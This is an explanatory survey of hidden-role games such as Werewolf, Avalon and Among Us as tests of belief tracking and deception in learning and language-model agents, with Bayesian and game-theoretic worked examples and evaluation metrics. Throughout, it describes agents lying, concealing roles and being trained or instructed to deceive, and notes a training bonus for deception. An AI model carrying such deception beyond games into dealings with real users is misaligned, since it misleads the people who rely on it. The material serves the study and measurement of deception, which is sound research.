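# Hidden-role games as tests of belief tracking and deception in learning agents

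## What are hidden-role games, and why are they given to learning agents?

In a hidden-role game, players belong to secret sides or hold secret roles. Usually, a minority who know one another play against a majority who know only how many opponents they have. The majority wins by identifying those opponents through discussion, votes and clues in players' actions, and the minority wins by going unrecognised for long enough. Hobbyists call these social deduction games. Computer scientists have used three in particular, Werewolf, Avalon and Among Us, to train and test learning agents, which are programs that choose actions and improve with experience.

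### The rules of three games

Werewolf and Mafia are the same game with different themes. A moderator secretly gives each player a role and tells the werewolves who their partners are. Play then alternates between night and day. At night, while the others keep their eyes shut, the werewolves agree on a player to kill, and the seer (the detective in Mafia) picks one player and learns from the moderator whether that player is a werewolf. During the day, the moderator announces who died, and the survivors argue and then vote one player out of the game. The villagers win if they vote out every werewolf, and the werewolves win once they make up half of the remaining players.

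AIWolf, a Japanese research project that holds contests for Werewolf-playing programs, uses a five-player version of the game with an extra role, the "possessed". The other players are a seer, a werewolf and two villagers without powers (Kano, Watanabe and colleagues, 2025, *AIWolfDial 2025*). The possessed wins if the werewolf wins but is human, so the seer's check shows the possessed as human. Neither the possessed nor the werewolf knows at the start who the other is.

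Avalon does not eliminate players. In the five-player game, three players are good and two are evil, and the two sides compete over up to five quests. A leader proposes a team of two or three, everyone votes openly on the proposal, and if a majority approves, each team member secretly plays a success card or a fail card. Good players must play success, but evil players may play either, and a single fail card makes the quest fail. The cards are shuffled before they are revealed, so players learn how many team members sabotaged the quest but not which ones. Good needs three successful quests to win. Evil wins if three quests fail or if players reject five proposals in a row. One good player, Merlin, knows who is evil but has to steer the votes without showing it, because if good completes three quests, an evil player called the Assassin gets one guess at who Merlin is, and a correct guess wins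 the game for evil.

In Among Us, a video game from 2018, crewmates walk around a spaceship and complete small tasks, while one or more impostors pretend to work and kill crewmates when nobody is looking. In the standard game, players talk only in meetings, which begin when someone reports a body or presses an emergency button and end in a vote on whom to eject. The crew wins by finishing the tasks or ejecting every impostor. The impostors win if there are as many of them as crewmates, or if the crew fails to repair a sabotage. Much of the evidence is about who was in which room, and with whom.

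### One morning in a five-player village

Suppose Ana, Ben, Chloe, Dov and Eva are playing the AIWolf version. It is the first morning, nobody has died, and the seer has already checked one player. Ana says, "I am the seer, and Ben is the werewolf." Ben replies, "I am the seer. I checked Chloe and she is human. Ana accused me before anyone had asked her anything." Eva says she would rather listen for now. Dov, an ordinary villager, must decide how to vote.

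Before anyone spoke, each of the other four had one chance in four of being the werewolf. This is the base-rate guess, which a player can make from the known number of each role without watching the game. Then two players claim a role that only one can hold. If Dov assumes that one of them is the real seer, and that ordinary villagers do not claim the role, five arrangements remain. In four of them, one of Ana and Ben is the seer and the other is the werewolf, with Chloe and Eva as the villager and the possessed player in either order. In the fifth, Ben is the seer, Ana is the possessed player and Eva is the werewolf. Chloe is not the werewolf in any of the five, but Ana and Ben are each the werewolf in two. To tell them apart, Dov has to use Bayesian updating, judging how likely a seer, a werewolf or a possessed player would be to talk as these two did. His assumptions may also be wrong,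 since one entry in the 2025 contest, GPTaku, included an expert tactic in which a plain villager claims to be the seer.

In fact Ana is the seer, Ben is the werewolf and Eva is the possessed. Besides denying his role, Ben will need a second invented result tomorrow that fits the first one, his votes and whatever the night reveals. He must also hide any knowledge that a seer could not have. And he has to track how far Dov believes him, since Dov's vote may decide the game.

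Real games get complicated faster than this. *Revac* (Arya, Anish and Ranjan, 2026) describes a Mafia game in which two players claimed to be the detective and accused each other, while two more claimed to be the doctor, a role that protects one player each night. One of these doctors said he had protected the second detective, and the other said he had saved himself. The paper's agent, a language-model system that won a Mafia contest at the NeurIPS 2025 conference, reasoned that the self-saving doctor's story explained why nobody had died that night, and that the rival doctor's story was suspiciously convenient for the second detective. It correctly concluded that the second detective and his protector were probably the Mafia pair. This is a selected example, so it illustrates the reasoning the game requires but doesn't measure how often an agent succeeds at it.

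### Policies, beliefs and lies

An agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses an action from what it has observed. In current work, the policy is usually a neural network. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy so that actions that led to reward become more frequent, where a reward is a number used as the training signal, for instance 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues, 2024) explains that this method can only strengthen behaviour that the agent already produces occasionally. A complex behaviour may take so long to occur by chance that the algorithm never gets to strengthen it.

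Self-play, in which agents learn by playing against copies or earlier versions of themselves, eases the problem. As Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues point out, a beginner that trained against a grandmaster would lose every game and so never receive a reward. Against another beginner it wins sometimes, and its opponent improves as it does. In a hidden-role game, what is worth learning also depends on how players on both sides behave. A werewolf gains by posing as the seer only if villagers trust players who claim that role, and villagers have reason to trust them only if real seers tend to speak up.

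A role belief is the set of probabilities a player assigns to the possible arrangements of the other players' roles. For example, Dov could give equal probability to each of his five arrangements. Belief tracking means keeping these probabilities and revising them correctly as evidence arrives. A second-order belief is a belief about what another player believes, such as Ben's estimate of how strongly Dov suspects him. Psychologists treat all this as part of theory of mind, which *Reading wild minds*, a comparison of seven primate species, defines as the ability to identify hidden mental states from visible behaviour.

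Deception here means behaviour that makes another player believe something false and that the agent chooses, or training reinforces, because of that effect. Ben's speech deceives with both a lie and true statements. He lies when he says "I am the seer", which he knows is false. "She is human" is true, and Ben knows this without having checked anyone because he is the only werewolf. He says it because a correct result makes his false claim more believable and may win Chloe over. His remark about Ana's timing is also true and meant to mislead.

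Eva's silence is concealment, which means withholding information that would give a player away. Tanaka, Uchiyama and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What to Say*, built an AIWolf agent around the choice of whether to speak. It drafts private thoughts during the conversation, has a language model score each one from 1 to 5, and when the floor is open normally speaks only if the best score is at least 4. The score depends partly on whether the remark would leak secret information or raise suspicion. Silence is also risky, since other players may read it as a refusal to cooperate. Whether concealment amounts to deception depends on what it does to the other players' beliefs. A seer who keeps quiet on the first day may only leave the werewolf ignorant, but a Merlin who deliberately votes for a bad team to look like an uninformed player plants a false belief. Merlin is on the good side, so deception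 in these games is not limited to the minority.

A false statement is also weaker evidence about an agent than it looks. *Overview of AIWolfDial 2019 Shared Task* (Kano, Aranha and colleagues, 2019) describes an entry called Dreaming, which searched other players' sentences for keywords, kept a tally of "belief points" for each player, and voted against whoever had the fewest. As werewolf or possessed, it could also claim to be the seer if no more than one player had already done so. The tally is a crude, hand-written version of a belief about roles, but the false claim follows from a counting rule, and the program never estimates what the listeners think. The same problem arises with language models. In the agent of Tanaka and colleagues, the model words the false claim, but the designers chose the strategy. When the agent plays the possessed, they insert into its memory an instruction to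 claim the seer's role, with a weight of one million so that the agent almost always retrieves it.

Kano and colleagues (2025) call it an open question how far language models can lie, because they say lying requires holding conflicting models of a person at the same time. Not every false statement requires this, as Dreaming's counting rule shows. The requirement is more plausible for lies that have to survive questioning, like Ben's, where the liar must keep the true game and the pretended one separate for several days.

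### Why researchers chose these games

The question behind much of this work is whether social competition pushes learners to represent others' roles and beliefs. Primatologists have asked a similar question about evolution. According to the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis, which Humphrey conceived and Byrne and Whiten elaborated, primates evolved large brains because they had to outwit members of their own group in competition for food and mates. Dunbar and Shultz (2017), in *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?*, grant that tactical deception is more frequent in species with a relatively larger neocortex, but object that the hypothesis does not explain why animals would stay in groups whose members exploit them.

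Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, apply the idea to artificial learners. An individual that understands others better can predict and control them while becoming harder to predict itself, which puts pressure on the others to catch up. When some learn to cheat, others learn to detect cheating, and the cheats then look for ways to avoid detection. The team hopes that such a race would keep giving agents new situations to learn from. It doubts that two-player zero-sum games can do so for long, because the range of strategies worth playing shrinks as skill rises. This argument rests on an analogy and could fail, because a policy that wins by habit, such as always voting with the majority, earns the same reward as one that works out who the werewolf is. Researchers therefore have to measure whether training yields beliefs separately from whether agents win.

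Researchers can measure belief tracking and deception in hidden-role games because the game server holds the true roles, which they can compare with what an agent guessed or claimed. In their 2019 overview, the AIWolf organisers Kano and colleagues also present Werewolf as the next grand challenge after Go, in which both players see the whole board. They further propose it as a test of dialogue systems, arguing that a player who talks vaguely or contradicts himself will lose.

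Dmitry Davidoff, then a psychology student at Moscow State University, created Mafia in 1986, and Andrew Plotkin turned the mafiosi into werewolves in 1997. The AIWolf project began its contests in 2014. Toriumi, Inaba and colleagues (2016), in *Development of Game AI by using Collective Intelligence*, report that the first had 38 entrants and 15 finalists. Many of the programs that followed exchanged statements in a fixed protocol instead of ordinary sentences. Kajiwara, Toriumi and Inaba, in *Design of Agent in "Are you a Werewolf?" using Reinforcement Learning*, applied reinforcement learning to the game soon after programs began to beat professionals at shogi, and others later used deep neural networks. In early 2023, *Playing the Werewolf game with artificial intelligence for language understanding* reported that nobody had published an agent that directly understood natural language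 and played Werewolf in it, although contest entries like Dreaming had been matching keywords for years. Within months, agents built on language models were doing so. *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game* (2023) combined language models with reinforcement learning by having a language model propose actions and a trained policy choose among them. The consent form for the 160 people recruited for its human tests warned that the agents might be dishonest.

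In 2025, seven of the eight teams in AIWolf's natural-language contest used language models. The organisers found the five-player games fairly coherent. In a new 13-player track, where three werewolves could whisper to each other at night, agents left direct questions unanswered, missed important role claims and agreed with each other one after another, and the werewolves showed little teamwork. The eighth team, mille, added English sentences to a rule-based program from 2017 and won 44 per cent of its 77 five-player games. Character-Lab, which used GPT-5 mini and a module for updating probabilities over hidden roles, won 35 per cent of 74. With so few games, the gap could easily be due to chance, and Kano and colleagues caution that a program's win rate also depends on which teammates and opponents it drew.

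## What should a rational player believe, and when should it conceal?

Dov, the villager who heard two neighbours both claim to be the seer, had to weigh each possible arrangement of roles by how likely it was to produce those speeches. Bayes' rule is the formula for doing so. If r is a complete assignment of roles and e is a new piece of evidence, then

P(r | e) = P(e | r) × P(r) / Σ P(e | r′) × P(r′)

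P(r) is the prior, the probability the player gave to r before the evidence e arrived, and P(r | e) is the posterior, the probability afterwards. P(e | r) is the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if r were true. Dividing by the sum over every possible assignment r′ makes the posteriors add up to 1. The player's first prior is the base-rate guess, and each posterior becomes the prior for the next piece of evidence.

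### One fail card

In five-player Avalon without Merlin, a good player, A, knows that two of the other four players are evil. The evil pair could be BC, BD, BE, CD, CE or DE, each with probability 1/6. B is in three of these pairs, so A assigns probability 1/2 to B being evil, and the same goes for C, D and E.

B and C go on the first mission, and exactly one fail card turns up. If A believes that evil players always sabotage, A can rule out BC as the evil pair, because they would have produced two fail cards, and DE, because they would have produced none. The other four pairs would each have produced exactly one, and each now has a probability of 1/4. B is in two of those pairs, so B's probability of being evil is still 1/2, and the same is true of C, D and E.

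A has still learned that one of B and C is evil, and so is one of D and E. This matters when A proposes a team of three. A team of A, B and C certainly contains an evil player, as does a team of A, D and E. But A, B and D are all good if the evil pair is CE, which has a probability of 1/4, up from 1/6 before the mission. An agent that stored only a separate suspicion of 1/2 for each of the other four players could not distinguish these teams. An agent should therefore keep beliefs over whole role assignments, as does DeepRole, an Avalon program trained without language. With Merlin in the game, each evil pair leaves an ordinary good player A with two candidates for Merlin, so A starts with twelve assignments to consider.

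Now suppose each evil player sabotages with probability 0.8, independently of the other. DE still could not have produced a fail card. Each of the four mixed pairs produces exactly one with probability 0.8, and BC does so with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. The priors are equal, so A divides each likelihood by the total, 3.52, which gives BC about 0.09 and each mixed pair about 0.23. A then adds up the pairs that contain each player. The probability that B is evil rises to about 0.55 and the probability that D is evil falls to about 0.45, because A must now allow for two evil players on the mission, one of whom held back.

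The calculation also assumes that evil players decide independently whether to sabotage. But they know each other, and they might have a convention that only one of them sabotages when they are on a mission together. If A expected them to always follow it, the single fail card would be equally likely under all five remaining pairs, and the probability of being evil would be 0.6 for B and 0.4 for D. If C is good, C doesn't need this calculation, because C knows that B played the fail card. But C's accusation doesn't help A much, because an evil C would also accuse B.

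### What restraint buys

Suppose instead that the mission of B and C succeeds. If A expects evil players to sabotage every time, the evil pair must be DE, and B's probability of being evil drops to 0. If A expects each evil player to sabotage with probability 0.8, the likelihood of success is 1 if the evil pair is DE, 0.2 for each pair that includes only one of B and C, and 0.04 for BC, so B's probability of being evil is 0.24. At a sabotage rate of 0.5, it is 0.38.

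| Sabotage rate A expects | B evil, after one fail card | D evil, after one fail card | B evil, after a success | D evil, after a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.62 |

So A needs a correct model of how evil players behave, as well as the cards, to work out the correct belief. An evil B can use the same numbers to calculate what it gains by not sabotaging a mission. If the observer expects evil players to sabotage every time, one success card makes the observer certain that B is good and that D and E are evil, although at least one of them is innocent. The card has no effect on an observer who expects evil players to let small missions pass, and the probability that B is evil stays at 1/2. In both cases B has given the good side one of the three successes it needs.

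There is a limit to how far this kind of cover can mislead a good reasoner. If evil players really do sabotage with probability 0.8, then B will turn out to be evil after 24 per cent of these successes, which is exactly what A believes. A is wrong about B in some games, but not on average. An evil player can mislead A systematically only while A has the wrong model of evil play. (Researchers have also built a training bonus for deception out of the Bayes factor, the ratio of two likelihoods like these.)

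How often evil players should sabotage depends on what observers expect, which should in turn depend on how often evil players sabotage. Game theorists resolve this circularity by looking for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which neither side can do better by changing only its own.

### How large a mafia balances the game?

In *Mafia*, Braverman, Etesami and Mossel (2008) solved a version of the game for large populations. A city has R residents, of whom M belong to the mafia. After each vote, the residents learn which side the eliminated player was on. Players care only about whether their side wins. The model also assumes that all residents can announce a message at the same time.

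Without a detective, the citizens' best strategy is to vote out somebody at random. Every resident picks a number, they all announce their numbers together, and the sum determines whom they eliminate. One honestly random number is enough to make the result random, so the mafia cannot rig it. No other strategy does better, because the mafiosi can copy whatever the citizens do until they hold a majority. Their behaviour then has the same likelihood under every assignment of roles, and the citizens learn nothing beyond the roles of the dead. The citizens can only use the base rate to guess the roles of the players still alive, so the imitation keeps them ignorant without giving them a false belief.

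Under these strategies, the two sides have comparable chances when the number of mafiosi, M, is on the order of the square root of the number of residents, R. In simulations, Braverman and colleagues found even odds at about 0.643 × √R, or roughly 64 mafiosi among 10,000 residents. The square root appears because M(M − 1)/R stays constant on average from one day to the next. In a city of a million with 10,000 mafiosi, this value starts at about 100. If it stays there, the mafia will make up half of the survivors when about 400 people are left, and from then on the mafia can't lose. With 100 mafiosi, the value starts at about 0.01, and the citizens usually catch all of them in time.

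The exponent is one half because the citizens eliminate somebody in only one of every two rounds. Braverman and colleagues conjectured that if the citizens acted in a fraction α of the rounds, the mafia size that balances the game would be of order R to the power α, and *A Theoretical Study of Mafia Games* (2008) offers a proof. With two killings for every vote, a mafia of about 100, instead of 1,000, would balance a city of a million.

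If the city has a single detective, the mafia must be a fixed fraction of the population to have a comparable chance. The detective helps more by confirming who is innocent than by finding mafiosi, because he will probably die with about half of the mafiosi still unchecked, which is too many for random voting to overcome. In the strategy that Braverman and colleagues use for their proof, the detective investigates quietly for a while, sends an encrypted list of confirmed citizens to everyone on it, and then asks the city to vote him out. His death reveals his role and so proves that the list is genuine. The citizens on the list can then trust one another and coordinate the daily vote in secret, much as the mafia coordinates its killings. If several players claim to be the detective, the city eliminates all of them in turn, which removes any reason for a mafioso to make the claim. This rule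 is workable in a large city, but Dov's village of five has too few players for it.

That strategy needs secret messages, but Braverman and colleagues also give one that works without them. The detective waits until he has cleared more than half of the survivors, then publishes their names and has himself voted out. The cleared players then form a majority and remove everybody else. This strategy has a much weaker guarantee. If the mafia is smaller than 1/72 of the city, the proof shows that the detective has at least a 1 in 108 chance of getting that far. Success does not become certain as the mafia shrinks, because the mafia may kill the detective before he publishes anything.

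These results establish which side has a chance, but not the best possible play when there is a detective. *How to Defeat a Mafia (of Size 1)* (Brand, 2026) finds it for one mafioso and one detective. On the first day, every player posts an anonymous encrypted message declaring "villager" or "detective". If two detective messages appear, one must come from the mafioso, so everyone else is honest. The villagers identify the two claimants, vote out one at random and, if that was the detective, vote out the other the next day. With five or more players, the mafioso is certain to lose this way, so he does better to declare himself a villager.

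In that case the only detective message is genuine. It lists all the other players in random order, locked so that the group can open it one name at a time. The village votes out players from the top of the list while the detective checks players from the bottom, so the village never wastes a vote on the detective or on anyone already cleared. The mafioso never learns who the detective is. With five players, the mafioso has a 1 in 6 chance of winning. Without a detective, he would have an 8 in 15 chance, by the formula that Brand takes from *A mathematical model of the Mafia game* (2010). For larger groups of n players, Brand computes that the mafioso's chance is close to 1/n when n is odd and 1.5/n when n is even, and conjectures that the pattern continues.

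The argument works because a lone mafioso can't hide among the villagers and pose as the detective at the same time, so the players who make the declaration he doesn't choose are all honest. Two mafiosi could take one disguise each, and the best play for that case is still unknown. The AIWolf village is closer to the two-mafioso case, since the possessed player can claim to be the seer while the werewolf keeps quiet, or the other way round. So Brand's result doesn't show that Ben was wrong to bluff.

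### Equilibrium among strangers

In *Hidden-Role Games*, Carminati, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ask what an equilibrium should mean when players don't know their teammates. The usual concept, Nash equilibrium, requires only that no player can gain by changing strategy alone. A team can satisfy it and still play badly if improving would require two members to change together.

Their definition splits every player into two personalities. Good-B decides what B does when B draws a good role, and evil-B decides when B draws an evil one. The others see B act without knowing which personality is in charge. All the good personalities then form one team with fixed members, and all the evil ones form another. If x is the good team's joint strategy, y is the evil team's, and u(x, y) is the good team's expected result, the value of the game is

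max over x of ( min over y of u(x, y) )

The good team commits to a plan first, and the evil team, knowing that plan, makes the best possible reply. A hidden-role equilibrium is a plan that does as well as possible for the good team under these conditions, so its value is guaranteed even against the strongest opponents.

The order in which the teams commit to their strategies matters a great deal in hidden-role games, unlike in two-player poker, where the guaranteed payoff is the same whichever side commits first. If the evil team had to commit first, the good team could include a long password in its strategy and have every good player announce it at the start. The evil players could not know the password, so they would be exposed immediately.

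The good team's chance of winning also depends on how its members can communicate. Carminati and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which one of n players is secretly an adversary, everyone chooses 0 or 1 at the same time, and the good team wins only if all n choices match. If players can only talk in public, the adversary works out which number the others are more likely to choose and picks the opposite. The good team then wins with probability 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, no better than without communication. With private channels, it wins with probability 1/(n + 1). For five players, private channels raise the probability from 1/16 to 1/6.

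Private channels help because they let the good players act as if they had a trusted mediator. Every good player tells the mediator everything they know, the mediator recommends an action to each player, good or evil, and the good players follow the recommendation. Evil players may lie to the mediator, but only by giving reports that a good player could have given. Real games have no mediator, but players can simulate one with a set of cryptographic methods called secure multi-party computation, provided that evil players are a strict minority. If the evil players are also perfectly coordinated, the equilibrium becomes practical to compute, because the problem reduces to a two-player game between the mediator and a single adversary.

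Carminati and colleagues also work out how much hiding the roles can reduce the good side's chance of winning. In the worst case, a game that the good side would always win with public roles becomes one that it wins only with the probability of the most likely assignment of teams. With two evil players among five, there are ten equally likely assignments, so the chance can fall from certainty to 1/10. This happens in a game where all the good players must name the correct teams straight away. Avalon is easier for them because they get several attempts and gain evidence along the way.

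### Merlin's problem

Merlin wants the good side to act on what he knows, but each time he uses his knowledge, he risks showing the Assassin that he has it.

The Assassin can also use Bayes' rule to infer who Merlin is. Suppose the good players are A, B and C, and the Assassin thinks each is equally likely to be Merlin. A leader proposes a team with an evil player on it. Suppose ordinary good players vote against half of such teams, and Merlin votes against nine in ten. A votes against the team, while B and C vote for it. The likelihood of these votes is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.225 if A is Merlin, and 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.025 if B is, or if C is. The probability that A is Merlin therefore rises from 1/3 to 0.82. If Merlin rejected six in ten such teams instead, it would rise only to 0.43. If Merlin rejected exactly half, the Assassin would learn nothing from the votes, but Merlin's votes would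 help the good side no more than any other good player's.

To strike this balance, Merlin needs second-order beliefs. He must estimate how a player without his knowledge would vote on the evidence so far, and how strongly the Assassin already suspects him of being Merlin.

Carminati and colleagues computed exact equilibrium values for several versions of Avalon, assuming private communication in each. Some versions add roles. Mordred is an evil player who is not revealed to Merlin. Percival is a good player who is shown Merlin and the evil player Morgana, but not told which is which.

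| Special roles | Good wins, 5 players | Good completes three missions, 5 players | Evil then names Merlin, 5 players | Good wins, 6 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.300 | 0.300 | – | 0.333 |
| Merlin | 0.667 | 1.000 | 0.333 | 0.750 |
| Merlin, one Mordred | 0.410 | 0.669 | 0.387 | 0.525 |
| Merlin, two Mordreds | 0.278 | 0.500 | 0.444 | 0.291 |
| Merlin, Percival, Mordred, Morgana | 0.558 | 0.905 | 0.383 | too large to solve |

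The value of 0.3 is the chance of finding the three good players in three tries, since there are ten possible trios. Five-player Avalon has two missions for two people and three missions for three. Carminati and colleagues show that the value stays the same if evil lets both two-person missions pass. Good then needs one more success, which requires sending exactly the three good players. Letting the first mission pass therefore doesn't reduce evil's chance of winning, but it doesn't make evil players look less suspicious either if everyone expects them to do it. In that case, a successful mission by B and C leaves the probability that B is evil at 1/2.

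When Merlin is the only special role, the mediator makes it possible for the good side to always complete its missions and leave the Assassin guessing among three players. Merlin secretly tells the mediator which three players are good. The two evil players can send false reports, but that makes three reports at most, and the good side has three missions on which to try the reported teams, so one must succeed. The mediator never reveals who sent which report, so the Assassin learns only who the good players are, which he already knew.

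In the version with two Mordreds, Merlin sees no evil players, yet the good side wins with probability 5/18, or about 0.28. This is higher than the 0.2 one would expect if the good side completed three missions with probability 0.3, as it does without Merlin, and survived the Assassin's guess two times in three. Merlin can still help by telling the mediator that he is Merlin, because in this equilibrium the evil players don't claim the role. The mediator then knows that one player, say A, is good. Six trios contain A, and the mediator tries three of them, ABC, ABD and ABE, so the good side completes its missions 50 per cent of the time instead of 30.

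The improvement also helps the Assassin, because even a perfect mediator can't use what it knows about Merlin here without revealing some of it. If the first trio succeeds, the Assassin has learned nothing and guesses correctly one time in three. If ABD succeeds after ABC has failed, the Assassin sees that the mediator kept A and B on both teams, and his chance of guessing correctly rises to one in two. The third attempt reveals just as much. The good side therefore wins with probability 1/6 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/18.

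*Subversive Conversations*, by the economists Antic, Chakraborty and Harbaugh, studies a related problem. Two players with the same interests have to reach a decision while an observer with different interests reads every message and can object. By taking turns revealing a little information at a time, they can reach the decision they want without the observer being able to tell whether it went against him. These players know they are allies, whereas Merlin has to speak to the whole table, and nobody else on his side knows whom to believe.

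### Protocols and ordinary talk

People playing in person mostly talk in public, without encrypting messages or running secure computations, and the theory covers this setting much less well. Carminati and colleagues prove that finding the value of a game with public communication is NP-hard even with only three players whose sides everybody knows, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. They leave open whether this value can be computed in finite time for hidden-role games in general. The Avalon values therefore should not be used to predict how often good players win when they argue aloud.

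The models also leave out most of what makes talk persuasive. A message is a symbol whose only effect comes from how likely each kind of player was to send it. Players in these models never hesitate, forget what they said earlier or believe a speaker because he sounds confident. Carminati and colleagues expect people to find most of the computed Avalon strategies inscrutable because they involve such intricate mixtures of probabilities.

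Human players also follow conventions that a perfect strategist would ignore. Suppose two good players and one evil player must elect one of themselves, and the elected player's side wins. The good side can win at most two times in three if its two role cards look the same, but it can win every time if they have slightly different marks. Each good player announces the mark on his card, and the group elects someone whose announcement is unique. The evil player can copy one mark, but the good player with the other mark will still be the only one to announce it. Ordinary good cards in Avalon decks often differ, but by strong convention players at every level don't use the difference.

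An equilibrium strategy protects a team against opponents who know its plan and reply perfectly, but a learning agent usually meets opponents who do neither. If the evil players sabotage every chance they get, the agent should base its beliefs on that habit, even though no equilibrium strategy includes it. A player with an accurate model of flawed opponents can win more often than the equilibrium guarantees, but it loses that guarantee if they change how they play.

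## How can one tell whether an agent tracks the other players or merely wins?

A village gets the same reward whether it catches its werewolf by luck or by working out who he is, so researchers need evidence beyond the result. They can check votes, ask agents what they believe, or train a network to output its guesses about roles. They can also search the network's internal activity for those guesses, or change what an agent believes and see whether it acts differently.

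### Wins and votes

An agent's win rate also depends on its teammates, its opponents and the balance of the rules. In some games it can't reveal belief tracking at all. Braverman and colleagues studied a version of Mafia without a detective, in which random voting is the citizens' best strategy. A citizen who reasons perfectly would win that game as often as one who votes at random.

Winning also takes more than correct beliefs, since a villager who has identified the werewolf still has to persuade the others. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) therefore treats inferring hidden roles from the dialogue and changing how the group votes as separate skills in its Werewolf and Avalon environments. Mirakhor's thesis, *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which includes the AmongUs-X benchmark, adds that agents can have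 high win rates without using deception.

Luck also affects win rates. If an agent wins half of 100 games, the 95 per cent confidence interval, roughly the range of true win rates that fit the result, runs from 40 to 60 per cent. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting an improvement from 50 to 55 per cent, a researcher would need about 1,500 games with each version of the agent.

Vote accuracy, the share of an agent's votes that land on a werewolf, reflects the agent's beliefs more closely. But agents don't always vote as they believe. *MafiaScope* (Karpov, Grigorenko and Ayuyev, 2026) presents a test bed for Mafia that privately questions every language model in the game after each public remark. In one recorded game, two Mafia members, Logan and Finley, criticised how another player, Gray, had interpreted the first night. A fourth player, Bailey, still classified Gray as a villager,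 and Bailey's confidence fell only from 80 to 75. Yet Bailey moved Gray to the top of its list of suspects and voted against Gray. Gray had just classified Logan as Mafia and Bailey as a villager, but then voted against Bailey. A tally of votes would not show that Gray had identified Logan correctly.

Imitation can also make vote accuracy misleading. If one villager accuses the right player and four others follow, all five votes count as correct, although only one player did any reasoning.

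### How to score a belief

Suppose A is a villager in a seven-player game with two werewolves, B and C. Before anyone speaks, A should give each of the other six players a 1/3 probability of being a werewolf. After a day of talk, A gives 0.7 to B, 0.3 to C, 0.5 to D, 0.2 each to E and F, and 0.1 to G. If A had to name two werewolves, A would name B and D.

Accuracy is the share of players whom A labels correctly. A is right about B, E, F and G, so its accuracy is four out of six. But a player who ignored the discussion and called everyone a villager would have the same accuracy.

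F1 gives no credit for innocent players whom A leaves alone. It combines precision, the share of the accused who really are werewolves, with recall, the share of the werewolves whom A accused:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Player A made two accusations and caught one of the two werewolves, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5. A player who accuses nobody scores 0, but accusing all six players gives a precision of 1/3 and a recall of 1, so F1 is again 0.5.

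Accuracy and F1 don't measure how sure A was. The log score is the average of ln p, where p is the probability A gave to the truth about each player. For B, p is 0.7, and for D, who is innocent, p is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A perfect log score is 0, and confident mistakes make it far lower. The Brier score is the average squared difference between A's probability that a player is a werewolf and the truth (1 for a werewolf, 0 for anyone else), so lower is better.

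| Player | Accuracy | F1 | Log score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.67 | 0.50 | −0.47 | 0.15 |
| Overconfident player | 0.67 | 0.50 | −1.05 | 0.30 |
| Base-rate guess (1/3 for everyone) | 0.67 | 0 | −0.64 | 0.22 |
| Two names drawn at random, on average | 0.56 | 0.33 | – | – |
| Accuses everyone | 0.33 | 0.50 | – | – |

The overconfident player names the same two suspects as A, but gives B and D 0.95 each, C 0.04 and the other three 0.02 each. Accuracy and F1 can't distinguish the two players. The log and Brier scores show that A has learned something, while the overconfident player scores worse than the base-rate guess. Without that guess for comparison, the log scores of −0.47 for A and −1.05 for the overconfident player would be hard to interpret.

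Scores computed one player at a time can also miss progress. In the earlier Avalon example, a single fail card left everyone's probability of being evil at 1/2, although it cut the possible evil pairs from six to four. A log score for individual players would not change, while one for pairs would rise from ln(1/6), or −1.79, to ln(1/4), or −1.39.

An agent is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right. For example, of the players it gives a 0.8 probability of being werewolves, 80 per cent should be werewolves. Karpov and colleagues found that the innocent players in a batch of 30 Russian-language games, run on DeepSeek, were far too confident. In the 722 role guesses with a stated confidence of 80 per cent or more, the average confidence was 89.6 per cent, but only 61.4 per cent of the guesses were correct. Good calibration wouldn't have proved that these agents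 tracked the other players, though, because an agent that simply gives every player the base rate is also perfectly calibrated.

Researchers also have to recompute the base-rate guess as the game goes on. If A's village votes out an innocent player and learns his role, two werewolves remain among five others, and the guess rises from 1/3 to 2/5. The guess also differs by role, because a werewolf knows its partners from the start. Averaging over all players therefore makes the villagers look better informed than they are.

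### What the players report

Asking an agent for its beliefs might change how it plays by giving it a chance to think the question through. MafiaScope avoids this by sending each question with a copy of the agent's conversation, so neither the question nor the answer enters the original. As a check, Karpov and colleagues ran 240 games, half of them without questions. The Mafia won 84 of 120 games with questions and 89 of 120 without. The confidence interval for the difference runs from −15 to +7 percentage points, which rules out a large effect but not a moderate one.

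The agents' answers were related to their later actions. In the 30-game batch, innocent agents voted for the player they had just ranked most suspicious in 176 of 204 cases (86 per cent), whereas a random choice would have matched in 23.5 per cent. The answers also became more definite. In the first round, 92 per cent of role guesses were "unknown", and the agents identified 1.5 per cent of the Mafia players they assessed. In the second round they identified 62.5 per cent, but this figure measures recall, so it would also rise if agents simply accused more people. Individual answers were unstable. When the researchers asked the same question five times at each of nine saved moments, 42 of the 90 pairs of answers disagreed, mostly during introductions and night actions.

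MafiaScope can also test second-order beliefs by asking an agent which players suspect it and comparing the answer with what those players report. Across 5,301 pairs, agents predicted suspicion 1,105 times, but the other player reported it only 420 times. Part of this gap may come from the definition, which counts a player as suspecting another only if it labels them as Mafia with a confidence of at least 50. Because reported suspicion was rare, an agent that always predicted no suspicion would have been right in 92 per cent of the pairs.

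Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?*, measured how a single message changes a belief. They took 200 seven-player Werewolf games between language models and marked 1,224 messages in which one player voiced suspicion of another or accused them outright. They gave 40 open-weight models the game record up to each of these messages and had them take the role of a surviving village-side player. Each model rated the accuser and the accused from −3 (surely village) to +3 (surely werewolf), then read the message and reported how far it had shifted each rating. Before the message, models with up to 4 billion parameters rated true werewolves 0.80 points above true villagers on average, and those with more than 10 billion rated them about 1.3 points above, whereas guessing from the base rate would produce no gap.

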